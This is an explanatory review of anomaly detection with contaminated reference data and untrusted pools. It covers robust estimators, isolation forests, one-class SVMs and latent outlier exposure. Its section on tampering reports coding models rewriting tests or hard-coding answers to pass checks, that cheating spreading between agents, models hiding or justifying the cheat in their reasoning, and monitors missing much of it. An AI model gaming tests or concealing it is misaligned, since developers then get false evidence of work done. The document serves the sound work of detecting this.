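# Anomaly detection with contaminated reference data and unlabeled untrusted examples

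## What contaminated and untrusted data are

Anomaly detection is the task of finding examples that do not belong with the rest of the data, such as a fraudulent payment among honest ones, a cracked part on a production line, or a scan with a tumor in a set of healthy ones. People rarely have enough labeled anomalies to train a program to recognize them, and new anomalies may not resemble earlier ones. The usual method is therefore to have a program, called a detector, build a model of normal examples from a reference set and flag whatever fits that model badly. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality.

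All of this assumes that the reference set is clean, and often it is not. When a bank trains a fraud detector on last year's payments, the training data includes fraud that nobody discovered. Reference data is contaminated when it contains unmarked anomalies like these and is used as if it were normal. The same bank probably also has a much larger log of payments that nobody has checked. This untrusted data may contain a lot of information about fraud, since it includes real cases, but no labels show which payments those are.

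### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a detector checks ten card payments, eight honest and two fraudulent. It gives each one an anomaly score, which is higher the less normal the payment looks. The standard probabilistic detector estimates a density p(x), roughly how common payments like x are among normal ones, and uses −log p(x) as the score, so rare kinds of payment score high. Suppose the honest payments score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7 (the 7 is an unusual purchase, a piano) and the fraudulent ones score 5 and 9.

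The bank needs a threshold to act on the scores. At 4.5, the detector flags both frauds and the piano payment. Its false alarm rate, the fraction of normal examples that it flags, is one in eight. At 8, it no longer flags the piano payment, but it misses one of the frauds. No threshold avoids both errors, because the piano payment scores higher than one of the frauds.

AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, so it measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. The ten payments give sixteen pairs of one fraud and one honest payment, and the fraud scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random scores would give 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't account for how rare the anomalies are. In a log of 100,000 payments with 100 frauds, a false alarm rate of 1% means that 999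 honest payments are flagged. Even if the detector catches every fraud, about ten in every eleven alarms are false.

In practice the bank would set the threshold at the score that only 1% of reference payments exceed. That works if the reference payments are honest. But if 2% of them are undiscovered frauds, and these have the highest scores, half of the frauds will score below the threshold and get through.

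"Anomaly" can mean either an example in a region where normal examples are rare or an example that a different process produced. Ruff and colleagues note this distinction but reasonably set it aside, because the detection methods they review are essentially the same for both. The distinction matters with an untrusted pool, where examples from the anomalous process can look normal. For example, a thief who buys groceries in ordinary amounts makes fraudulent payments that look typical. From here on, "anomaly" means an example from the anomalous process, whatever it looks like.

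### The contamination model and three data situations

Write P0 for the distribution of normal examples, P1 for the distribution of anomalous ones and π for the anomaly share. The contamination model is the assumption that the pool comes from the mixture

P = (1 − π)P0 + πP1.

Each example independently comes from P1 with probability π and otherwise from P0, and its source is not recorded. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) uses this model and assumes no knowledge of π, P0 or P1, except for a condition on P1 needed to estimate π.

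A pool of this kind can reveal anomalies that can't be detected from any single example. Suppose that 10% of honest payments are small online purchases, that 60% of frauds are, and that π is 2%. A log of 50,000 payments then holds about 4,900 honest small online purchases and 600 fraudulent ones. The total of 5,500 is about 500 more than a log without fraud would hold, which is far more than chance would explain, since chance moves the count by only a hundred or so. The excess is clear even though each purchase looks ordinary and only about one in nine is a fraud. Blanchard and colleagues note more generally that a single anomaly in a dense region of normal data looks normal, but many anomalies there make the pool more concentrated in that region than it should be.

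How a detector can use such an excess depends on what it can compare the pool with. Most of the research addresses one of three situations.

**(a) A contaminated reference set** is a single body of data that the detector treats as normal, although a fraction π of it is anomalous. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of financial transactions that already contain unnoticed fraud, and uses the name "Blind" for training that ignores the contamination. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) also starts from a training set with an unknown fraction of anomalies, and adds a very small number of labeled ones. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) reports that studies usually test contamination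 between 0 and 20%, and that the median anomaly share across 57 benchmark data sets of images and text is 5%. These figures describe benchmarks, so a bank cannot use them to determine its own π.

**(b) A clean reference set plus a pool.** The detector has a sample from P0 and an unlabeled pool from P. For example, an investigator might draw a thousand payments at random from the log, check each one and throw out the frauds. The normal payments in the pool then follow the same distribution as the payments she kept, so any systematic difference between the two sets must come from the anomalies. Blanchard and colleagues study this setting and do not require anomalies to be rare. Its weakness is that it needs a clean sample, and Ruff and colleagues consider data sets of entirely and confidently labeled normal examples rather rare in practice.

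**(c) A narrow trusted set plus a pool.** Suppose the investigator can vouch only for small domestic purchases, because only those customers answer the phone. Her trusted set contains no fraud, but it comes from a narrower distribution than P0. The pool therefore differs from it in two ways, by including both frauds and honest foreign purchases. A detector that flagged everything bought abroad would separate the pool from the trusted set very well but be nearly useless against fraud. The difference between normal examples in the trusted set and normal examples in the pool is a distribution shift, and the investigator cannot tell from unlabeled data alone which part of the gap is shift and which part is anomaly. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) build their data sets this way in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, with a trusted set that is a restricted and easy part of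 the whole.

### How anomalies get into the data

Methods for these situations usually rely on some combination of three assumptions. Rarity means that π is small. Independence means that whether one example is anomalous gives no information about which others are. Visible difference means that anomalies mostly fall where normal examples are sparse, at least in the features that the detector uses. How safe these assumptions are depends a good deal on how the anomalies got into the data.

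The mildest contamination is accidental. Ruff and colleagues mention an industrial machine that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while engineers were recording its "normal" behavior. Nobody chose the number of bad readings or disguised them, so it is often reasonable to assume that they are rare and look different from normal ones. Assuming that they are independent is less safe, because wear affects every reading after it starts.

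At the other extreme, someone deliberately inserts poisoned examples to change what a model learns. This attacker can choose how many to insert, choose whether they resemble each other, and make them look like ordinary data, and so controls whether each of the three assumptions holds.

An intermediate case is selection by an optimizing process, meaning any procedure that keeps or multiplies whatever does well on some measure. It doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If a bank already blocks suspicious payments, the fraud left in its log is what its filter missed, so selection has removed the visible difference between fraud and normal payments, at least on the features the filter uses. If thieves repeat whatever gets through, the remaining fraud also stops being rare.

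### Tampering among ordinary solutions

The most important case of selection for AI systems involves models that write code. Developers train such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, automatic tests compare its code's output with the expected output, and training makes the behavior that led to a pass more frequent. If the model can also edit the test file, it can pass either by solving the task or by changing the tests so that anything passes. Roger and colleagues call the second method measurement tampering, which means manipulating several measurements so that they indicate a good outcome that did not happen.

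Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Countdown-Code* how such solutions end up in training data. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for the solution and another with the check. They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally altered the check when it could not find an answer. They then kept only the attempts that passed, a common quality filter, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed without solving the puzzle, so the filter did not remove them.

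Detectors work better when anomalies are rare, and the initial anomaly share here was only 1.2%. But after training on the filtered attempts and then by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the puzzles. Other models changed little, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. A pool of a model's outputs may therefore be almost clean or almost entirely tampered, depending on the model and on when in training the outputs were collected.

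Independence also fails when models work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, built networks of 256 coding agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An investigator who checked a random sample of solutions to one problem would have learned very little about π for the other. The planted cheater makes this case artificial, but solutions that agents copy from each other are not independent.

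Visible difference is harder to judge. A rewritten test file is easy to spot, but programmers also edit tests in their normal work, and not all cheating touches the test file. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any pass must involve cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects and on 2.9% of those in a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. The explanation that comes with the code is also unreliable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning often left the cheat out of their written reasoning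 or presented it as legitimate.

These examples are hard to label because the test result was the label, and the developer has the task, the code and a pass for each solution, whether it is honest or tampered with. Finding out more means reading the code, which is slow, or asking another model to read it, which is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the realistic ones. Khalifa and colleagues chose a puzzle based on sums, which anyone can check, so that they could count the cheating. Roger and colleagues point out that on hard tasks, overseers cannot just label a sample of the untrusted examples, because they do not understand those examples.

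Developers also cannot count on training that never rewards cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) write that the industry has no general solution to this problem, and they advise laboratories to plan for some cheating to slip through. Anthropic writes in its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that the problem gets harder as models advance.

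### Unusual mechanisms

If a tampered solution can look ordinary from outside, a detector might do better to examine the computation that produced it. Paul Christiano proposed this in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model knows but does not report. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. On a set of cases without tampering, the predicted images show a diamond for the normal reason, which is that the diamond is there. When the predicted images show a diamond in a new case, the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection is to determine whether they do so for the same reason or for a different one, such as someone having put a fake in front of the cameras. The method looks for abnormal processing rather than strange inputs,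 because a model can process a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally.

Erik Jenner gives a later and more practical statement of the problem in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. The detector has access to the model and a set of trusted inputs, on which the model's behavior is assumed to be normal, and must classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. It may also have unlabeled untrusted inputs to learn from; with labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead assumes that the defender has only the finished model and a trusted set, with no untrusted inputs to learn from. Jenner concedes that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted formal definition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack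 of a good way to divide a network into individual mechanisms.

As a substitute, researchers compute an ordinary anomaly score from the model's internal activity instead of its input. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) does this with models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Small classifiers take the model's internal state at every layer as input, and the score is the distance of their outputs from the average on Alice's easy questions, adjusted for how much those outputs normally vary. The test is to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, which makes it an instance of situation (c). A detector that responded only to difficulty would get an AUROC of about 0.5.

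## How hidden anomalies distort a model of normal data

Many detectors, like the one in the quirky-model experiment, score an example by its distance from an average, adjusted for normal variation. They estimate both from the reference set, so any anomalies in that set change the scale used to score them.

Anomalies hidden in the reference data can shift the fitted model so that they look normal, which is called masking, or so that some normal examples look anomalous, which is called swamping. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives these effects as the reason for robust methods, which fit the majority of the data and then flag whatever deviates from that fit.

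### A worked example

Suppose 90% of the values in a reference set follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% are anomalies with the value 6. The usual score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, with an alarm above 3. A detector fitted to the normal values alone would give the anomalies a score of 6.

On the full set, the mean is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The variance is 0.9 from the spread of the normal values plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 6² = 3.24 from the gap between the two groups. The total is 4.14, so the standard deviation is about 2.03. The anomalies therefore score about 2.65, and the detector misses them. It would also miss more extreme anomalies. If they all have the value a, their score is 0.9a/√(0.9 + 0.09a²), which approaches 3 as a grows but never reaches it.

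Swamping occurs if the bank knows that the standard deviation is 1 and estimates only the mean from the contaminated set. The anomalies then score 5.4, so the detector catches them. But it accepts values from −2.4 to 3.6 as normal, instead of −3 to 3, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.27% to 0.84%.

The standard repair is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation on normally distributed data. In the example, the median is 0.14 and the MAD is 1.14, so the anomalies score about 5.1 and raise an alarm. Rousseeuw and Hubert apply the same repair to five length measurements, one of them misrecorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error scores only 1.79 with the mean and standard deviation, but more than 1,200 with the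 median and MAD.

### How much contamination an estimate can take

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data that would have to be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one observation is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is effectively 0% in a large data set. The median and the MAD have breakdown points of about 50%. No reasonable estimate can do better, because beyond that point the replaced values are the majority.

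A detector can miss anomalies even when contamination is below the 50% breakdown point of the median and MAD. If the anomaly share in the example rises from 10% to 30%, the median moves to 0.57 and the MAD to 1.84. The anomalies at 6 then score 2.96 and pass as normal. Neither estimate has broken down, but both have moved far enough to hide these anomalies.

Researchers usually study these smaller shifts with Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model. It is the same mixture, (1 − π)P0 + πP1, where P0 is assumed to have a known shape, such as a normal distribution, and P1 can be any distribution. An estimate is robust in this model if it stays close to the correct value for P0 whatever P1 is. Breakdown is a harsher test because it allows someone to choose which observations to replace.

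### Fitting the tightest part of the data

With several variables, an example can look normal on each one and still be an anomaly when they are considered together. Rousseeuw and Hubert use the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs, which had heavy bodies and small brains. An ellipse fitted to all 28 species stretches so far towards the dinosaurs that they end up near its edge.

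The minimum covariance determinant, or MCD, deals with this by fitting only the part of the data that is most tightly packed. The covariance matrix records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together, and its determinant measures the volume that the data spreads over. The MCD is the mean and covariance of the h examples with the smallest determinant, where h is at least half the data. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe the standard algorithm:

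1. Draw a few examples at random, one more than the number of variables, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of every example from that mean, adjusted for the covariance, and keep the h nearest.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance from those h examples and repeat step 2. The determinant can never rise, so the process eventually settles.
4. Do this from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
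5. Discard examples beyond a cutoff that only 2.5% of normal data would exceed, and compute the final mean and covariance from the rest.

The random starts are small because a small sample is more likely to contain no anomalies. At 10% contamination, three random examples are all normal 73% of the time, while fifty are all normal about 0.5% of the time.

On 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each, the MCD clearly exposed seven outliers that the ordinary mean and covariance missed. However, the MCD is less precise on clean data. With two variables and h at half the data, the raw MCD estimates variances with only 6% of the efficiency of the ordinary method, and step 5 raises this to 45.5%. A larger h uses more of the data but tolerates fewer anomalies. Hubert and colleagues also recommend more than five examples per variable. For a neural network layer with 4,000 values, that means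 over 20,000 examples, though regularized versions of the method can work with fewer.

### One-class support vector machines

Unlike detectors that assume normal data forms an ellipse, the one-class support vector machine draws a flexible boundary around most of the training data. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schoelkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) designed it to find a simple region, with the probability that a new example falls outside it set in advance by the parameter ν (nu). This parameter also limits the fraction of training examples that the boundary can leave out.

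Suppose a bank sets ν to 5%, so the boundary can leave out at most 5% of its reference payments. If 2% of the payments are scattered frauds, the boundary can leave out all of them, along with some honest payments. But if 10% are identical frauds, it can't leave them out, because identical examples always fall on the same side of the boundary and excluding them all would exceed the limit. The detector must therefore treat them as normal, however far they are from everything else. A larger ν would let the boundary exclude these frauds but wouldn't guarantee it, and to choose ν well, the bank would have to know roughly how much fraud it had missed.

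### Isolation forests and tight clusters

An isolation forest detects anomalies without modeling normal data. It builds many separate trees, each by repeatedly splitting the data at a random value of a random variable until every example is alone. Examples that need few splits on average get high anomaly scores.

In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the expected number of splits needed to isolate an example in data with one variable. Each gap between neighboring values contributes its length divided by the distance from the example to the far end of the gap, and the expected number of splits is the sum of these contributions. If ten honest payments have the values 0 to 9 and one fraud has the value 20, the fraud needs 1.6 splits on average, while the payment at 0, the easiest honest one to isolate,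 needs 3.4.

Now suppose there are five frauds, at 20, 20.01, 20.02, 20.03 and 20.04. Each needs at least 3.7 splits, because the trees must also separate it from its near-copies. The payment at 0 still needs 3.4 splits, so it now gets the highest anomaly score, and the cluster has caused both masking and swamping.

The usual defense is subsampling. In *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Ting and Zhou build each tree from a small random sample, 256 points by default, partly to counter these two effects. If a log of 50,000 payments contains 500 near-identical frauds, a sample of that size typically holds only two or three of them, and they are easy to isolate again.

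Subsampling reduces the number of anomalies in a tree without changing their share. If the log contained 5,000 near-identical frauds, each sample would contain about 26 of them. Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap needed to detect a whole cluster at the edge of the data grows with the square of the number of anomalies in it, so ten times as many frauds in a sample require a gap roughly a hundred times as wide.

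Smaller samples can help or hurt detection depending on the dataset, and someone without labels would not know which to expect. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) tested a related tree-based detector on mammography data with many near-identical anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.836 with all the data, 0.859 with samples of 256, and 0.914 with samples of four. On satellite data, AUROC fell from 0.692 with all the data to 0.611 with samples of four.

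Another option is to change how the trees split the data. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) introduced an isolation forest variant for clustered anomalies, and *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) found that less random splits isolate clustered outliers more easily.

Detectors that rely on neighbors do much worse. A common one scores each example by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, and once a cluster of anomalies has more than k members, the k nearest neighbors of each anomaly in it are other anomalies. Szalai and Horváth also made an artificial data set with a single tight cluster of anomalies. The isolation forest reached an AUROC of 0.956 on it. The neighbor-distance method got 0.002, far worse than guessing, because it scored nearly every anomaly as more normal than nearly every normal example.

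### Experiments that measure the damage

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Learning of Anomaly Detection in the Wild*, Berg, Felsberg and Ahlberg tested how much a small amount of contamination harms image anomaly detectors. They trained neural networks on normal images, either clean or with 2% anomalies mixed in, and tested them on equal numbers of normal and anomalous images. With photographs of cars as the normal class, contamination lowered the AUROC of their own method from 0.72 to 0.64. With microscope images of cells as the normal class and debris as the anomalies, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The cell data set had about a hundred times as many normal training images, so the kind of image may not be the only reason for the difference.

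In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a 2026 study of machine monitoring, Donné, Davis and colleagues tested nine detectors in two ways. In one experiment, they fitted each detector to a whole unlabeled pool and scored examples from that pool, as a bank might do to search last year's payments for missed fraud. Each anomaly in the pool had therefore helped to shape the model that scored it. In the other experiment, they trained each detector on one part of the data and scored a separate part, which is closer to checking new payments.

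The experiments measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC averages the fraction of alarms that are real as the threshold drops to catch more anomalies, so unlike AUROC, it depends on how rare anomalies are. In the first experiment, no method was best on every data set. Methods designed to discount suspected anomalies during training often helped, but not always. Even a small trusted set can make a large difference. On truck failures, one detector scored 0.07 without labels and 0.62 with labels for 5% of the clean training data, the best result on that data set.

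In the second experiment, Donné and colleagues raised the contamination step by step. The table gives the change in AUPRC relative to the lowest contamination level, which was 1.67% for the trucks and 4.5% for a set of server machines. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each example, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

| Data | Contamination in training | Autoencoder | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest |
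|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6.35% | −21.0% | −12.4% | −0.8% |
| Trucks | 14.5% | −28.6% | −34.6% | −2.5% |
| Trucks | 45.9% | −55.4% | −69.1% | −14.3% |
| Servers | 14.8% | −23.5% | −21.1% | −14.9% |
| Servers | 28.4% | −26.9% | −37.7% | −32.8% |
| Servers | 49.5% | −29.3% | −48.1% | −38.8% |

Contamination seems to barely affect the isolation forest on the truck data, but it does affect it on the server data, so the truck result alone would be a poor reason to trust the method. Donné and colleagues raised the contamination by removing normal examples, and at 45.9% only about one in fifty of the original normal truck examples remained. Some of the loss in performance must therefore come from having so little normal data. This shortage would hurt an isolation forest less than the other methods, since its trees use small samples anyway.

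Donné and colleagues found that, across the server machines, rising contamination hurt the autoencoder more when the anomalies were scattered than when they were close together, though the correlation was modest (0.40). This seems to conflict with the trouble that tight clusters cause. They suggest that scattered anomalies distort more of the learned model, while a cluster distorts only its own neighborhood. The autoencoder may also have missed many of the clustered anomalies even at the lowest contamination level, leaving less performance to lose. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that a detector can find the cluster.

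The best-known evidence on repeated anomalies comes from *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which compared 30 detection methods on 57 data sets. Han and colleagues copied the anomalies up to six times in both the training and the test data. At six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised methods had fallen by 16.43%, while methods that used labeled anomalies barely changed. They attribute the drop to the anomalies no longer being rare. *Sobolev Space Regularised Pre Density Models* (2023) gives another explanation, that copies give each anomaly close neighbors, so it no longer stands out. Copying makes anomalies less rare and also gives them close neighbors, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

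The distance between the anomalies and the normal data also matters. When Han and colleagues generated clusters of anomalies far from the normal data, the one-class support vector machine was the best unsupervised method. Newer detectors have not clearly outperformed older ones on the ADBench data. When Szalai and Horváth reran the comparison in October 2026, the isolation forest, a method from 2008, averaged 0.7632 over the full collection, and their new ensemble averaged 0.7634.

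### The coherent majority

All of these methods assume that normal examples outnumber the anomalies and resemble each other more than the anomalies do. The MCD depends on this assumption most directly, since it searches for the tightest half of the data and treats that half as normal.

In the earlier example of standard normal values mixed with identical anomalies at 6, the MCD with h at half the data still selects normal values when 47% of the data are anomalies. At 48%, the tightest half consists of all the anomalies and a few of the highest normal values. The center of the fitted model jumps from about 0 to 5.8, so the anomalies now count as normal. If the normal values are twice as spread out, the switch happens between 38% and 39%. A cluster of anomalies that is tighter than the normal data can therefore determine the model without being a majority.

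Normal data is often less coherent than this. Honest payments include groceries, rent and plane tickets, and there may be no majority kind, so a large batch of near-identical frauds could be the most tightly clustered group in the log. Tampering with tests in programming tasks could produce the same pattern. Honest solutions to a thousand tasks differ because the tasks differ, but a single edit that makes every test pass may work on many of them.

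Removing suspected anomalies and retraining doesn't fix the problem if the distorted model chose which examples to remove. A detector fitted to the solutions of the Countdown-Code model that cheated on nearly every puzzle would learn that cheating is normal and flag the honest solutions. No choice of h, ν or sample size can correct this, because which group is honest can't be determined from the data alone. When most of a pool may be bad, that information has to come from outside the pool.

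## Training a detector while guessing which examples are anomalous

Robust estimation limits how far hidden anomalies can move a fitted model, but it doesn't use those anomalies as examples of what to detect. Another approach estimates each example's unknown label along with the model. If the bank could guess correctly which of last year's payments were fraudulent, it would have a cleaner reference set and some examples of fraud.

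The bank could use good labels to train a good model, or a good model to produce good labels, but it starts with neither. The usual procedure is to fit a rough model to all the data, then alternate between guessing labels from the model's scores and refitting the model with those guesses.

### Dropping, down-weighting and relabeling

Methods differ in what they do with the highest-scoring examples. The simplest approach is to drop them and refit. In Qiu and colleagues' version, "Refine", training skips the highest-scoring fraction π of each small batch. This keeps the skipped frauds from distorting the model, but it also removes unusual honest payments, such as the piano, and the model learns nothing from the frauds.

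Down-weighting keeps every example but gives suspicious ones less influence. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* starts from each example's loss, which measures how badly the model fits it. The method chooses the weights that minimize the weighted average loss, subject to a limit on how unequal the weights can be. In one version, the weights are proportional to exp(−loss/λ), where λ depends on the limit. With λ = 2, a payment with a loss of 4 gets about a sixth of the weight of a payment with a loss of 0.4. The method doesn't require a value for π, but someone still has to choose the limit, which determines how much of the data can have almost no influence on training.

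High loss is an imperfect sign of an anomaly. Wu, Zhao and Tian, in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2022), point out that normal examples that are hard to learn are difficult to tell from contamination. Dropping or down-weighting these normal examples makes the detector even worse at recognizing them.

Relabeling goes further and treats the suspicious examples as anomalies, so training raises their scores and those of similar examples. This improves the detector most when the guesses are correct, but a wrong guess also does more harm, because the detector learns to flag honest payments.

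### Latent outlier exposure

Qiu and colleagues' own method, latent outlier exposure (LOE), relabels training examples. They named it after outlier exposure, an earlier technique that trains a detector on extra examples known to be anomalous. In LOE, the anomalies are already in the data and their labels are latent, meaning hidden.

LOE uses two losses that share one neural network with parameters θ. The normal loss Lₙ is low for examples that the network represents as normal, and the anomaly loss Lₐ is low for examples that it represents as anomalous. For instance, the network might turn each payment into a point, with Lₙ as the point's squared distance from a center and Lₐ as 1/Lₙ. Reducing Lₙ moves the point towards the center, and reducing Lₐ moves it away.

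Let yᵢ be 0 if example i counts as normal and 1 if it counts as anomalous. Training tries to minimize the total

L(θ, y) = Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ)Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢLₐ(xᵢ)]

over both the parameters and the labels, under the constraint that exactly πN of the N labels are 1. The user has to supply π. Without the constraint, training could label every payment anomalous and push them all far from the center, which would make the total almost zero and the detector useless.

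After one or two warm-up passes through the data, training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the labels fixed and change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and compute Sᵢ = Lₙ(xᵢ) − Lₐ(xᵢ) for each example. This is how much the total would fall if the example's label changed from normal to anomalous. Label the πN examples with the highest S as anomalous and the rest as normal.

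Each step lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure converges. It may converge to a local optimum, where neither step can lower the total even though a different set of labels would. In practice, Qiu and colleagues apply the constraint within each batch, which is simpler and uses less memory.

This version uses hard labels. The procedure can be overconfident, so Qiu and colleagues also tried soft labels, which give each suspicious example the value 0.5 instead of 1. Its loss is then the average of Lₙ and Lₐ. In both versions, the finished detector scores new examples with Lₙ alone, because new anomalies may not resemble those in the training data.

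### One update on six payments

Suppose that after the warm-up, six payments have the squared distances shown in the Lₙ column below. Two of the six are frauds, and the bank has correctly set π to one third.

| Payment | Truth | Lₙ | Lₐ | S | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small online purchase | honest | 0.25 | 4 | −3.75 | normal |
| Groceries | honest | 0.4 | 2.5 | −2.1 | normal |
| Groceries on a stolen card | fraud | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | normal |
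| Train ticket | honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | normal |
| Piano | honest | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | anomalous |
| Jewelry on a stolen card | fraud | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | anomalous |

The update correctly labels the jewelry anomalous, but it wrongly labels the piano anomalous and the stolen-card groceries normal. The procedure chooses these labels because their total loss is 2.9, whereas the true labels would give 5.9.

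The next step changes the parameters. For simplicity, suppose the network could adjust each payment's squared distance separately, with a step size of 0.1. The squared distance of the stolen-card groceries would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, making them look more normal, while the piano's would rise from 2 to 2.025. In a real network the payments share parameters, so other frauds that look like groceries would also move towards the center.

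Soft labels reduce the harm from the mistake about the piano. With a label of 0.5, the piano would move from 2 to 1.96, towards the center but more slowly than the payments labeled normal. Refine would skip the piano and the jewelry in this step. Neither alternative helps with the stolen-card groceries, which all three methods treat as normal.

### Results on images, tables and video

Qiu and colleagues compared LOE with Refine and with blind training, which treats every example as normal. All three methods used the same underlying detector. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), they treated one class at a time as normal and mixed in examples of the others. MVTec contains photographs of manufactured products, some with defects, and the video shows a pedestrian walkway. The table gives AUROC. For the image datasets, they set π to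 the true share of anomalies.

| Data | Contamination | Blind | Refine | LOE, hard | LOE, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| MVTec | 10% | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| MVTec | 20% | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Video | 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| Video | 20% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
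| Video | 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

Training on clean data gave 0.957 on CIFAR-10, so LOE recovered most of the performance lost to contamination. On the video, however, hard labels did worse than ignoring the contamination at every contamination level, and Refine did worse at 10% and 20%. Only soft labels beat blind training in every row.

The experiments on tables of numbers covered 30 data sets with 10% contamination. The results are F1 scores, which combine the fraction of anomalies caught with the fraction of alarms that are real. On a set of thyroid patients, blind training scored 0.43, Refine 0.55 and both versions of LOE 0.82. Clean training scored 0.78, so the detector had learned something useful from the hidden anomalies. With the same underlying detector, hard labels did worse than blind training on four of the 30 data sets, and soft labels did worse on one.

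These tests probably overstate the benefit of relabeling. Qiu and colleagues contaminated the tables and the MVTec images by adding random noise to anomalies from the test set and putting the results in the training data. They used a lot of noise to limit the leak of information, but the detector still learned from distorted versions of the anomalies it was later tested on. Relabeling would probably help less at a bank whose future frauds differ from its past ones.

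They also tested what happens when π is wrong. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points lowered the AUROC of hard labels by at most 1.4 points, and both versions always beat blind training. That is reassuring, but the labels already work well on CIFAR-10 when π is correct, so a wrong π may do more harm on other data sets. In the six-payment example, setting π to one half would also label the train ticket anomalous.

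### Estimating the anomaly share from one pool

A bank that doesn't know π might try to estimate it from the scores. Many methods look for a natural threshold and count the examples above it, but the scores of normal and anomalous examples often overlap so much that no such threshold exists. Patra and Ben Taieb describe two other approaches, taking the share from a similar data set where it is known or fitting a mixture of distributions to the scores.

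*FlexUOD* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two rankings of the same pool. The first ranks examples by their distance from the pool's average. The method then treats the examples with unusually large distances as suspects, measures every example relative to the average suspect, and ranks them again. If anomalies are rare, most suspects are normal examples, so the second ranking is poor and disagrees with the first. If anomalies are common, most suspects are real anomalies and the rankings agree. The estimate of π is the absolute rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

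In two examples, this gave an estimate of 0.057 when the true share was 0.05 and 0.291 when it was 0.3. One of the threshold methods gave nearly the same estimate for both pools, 0.152 and 0.159. When Liu and colleagues used the estimates to decide how many examples to flag, FlexUOD reached an F1 score of 0.645 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.601 for the best of twelve threshold methods.

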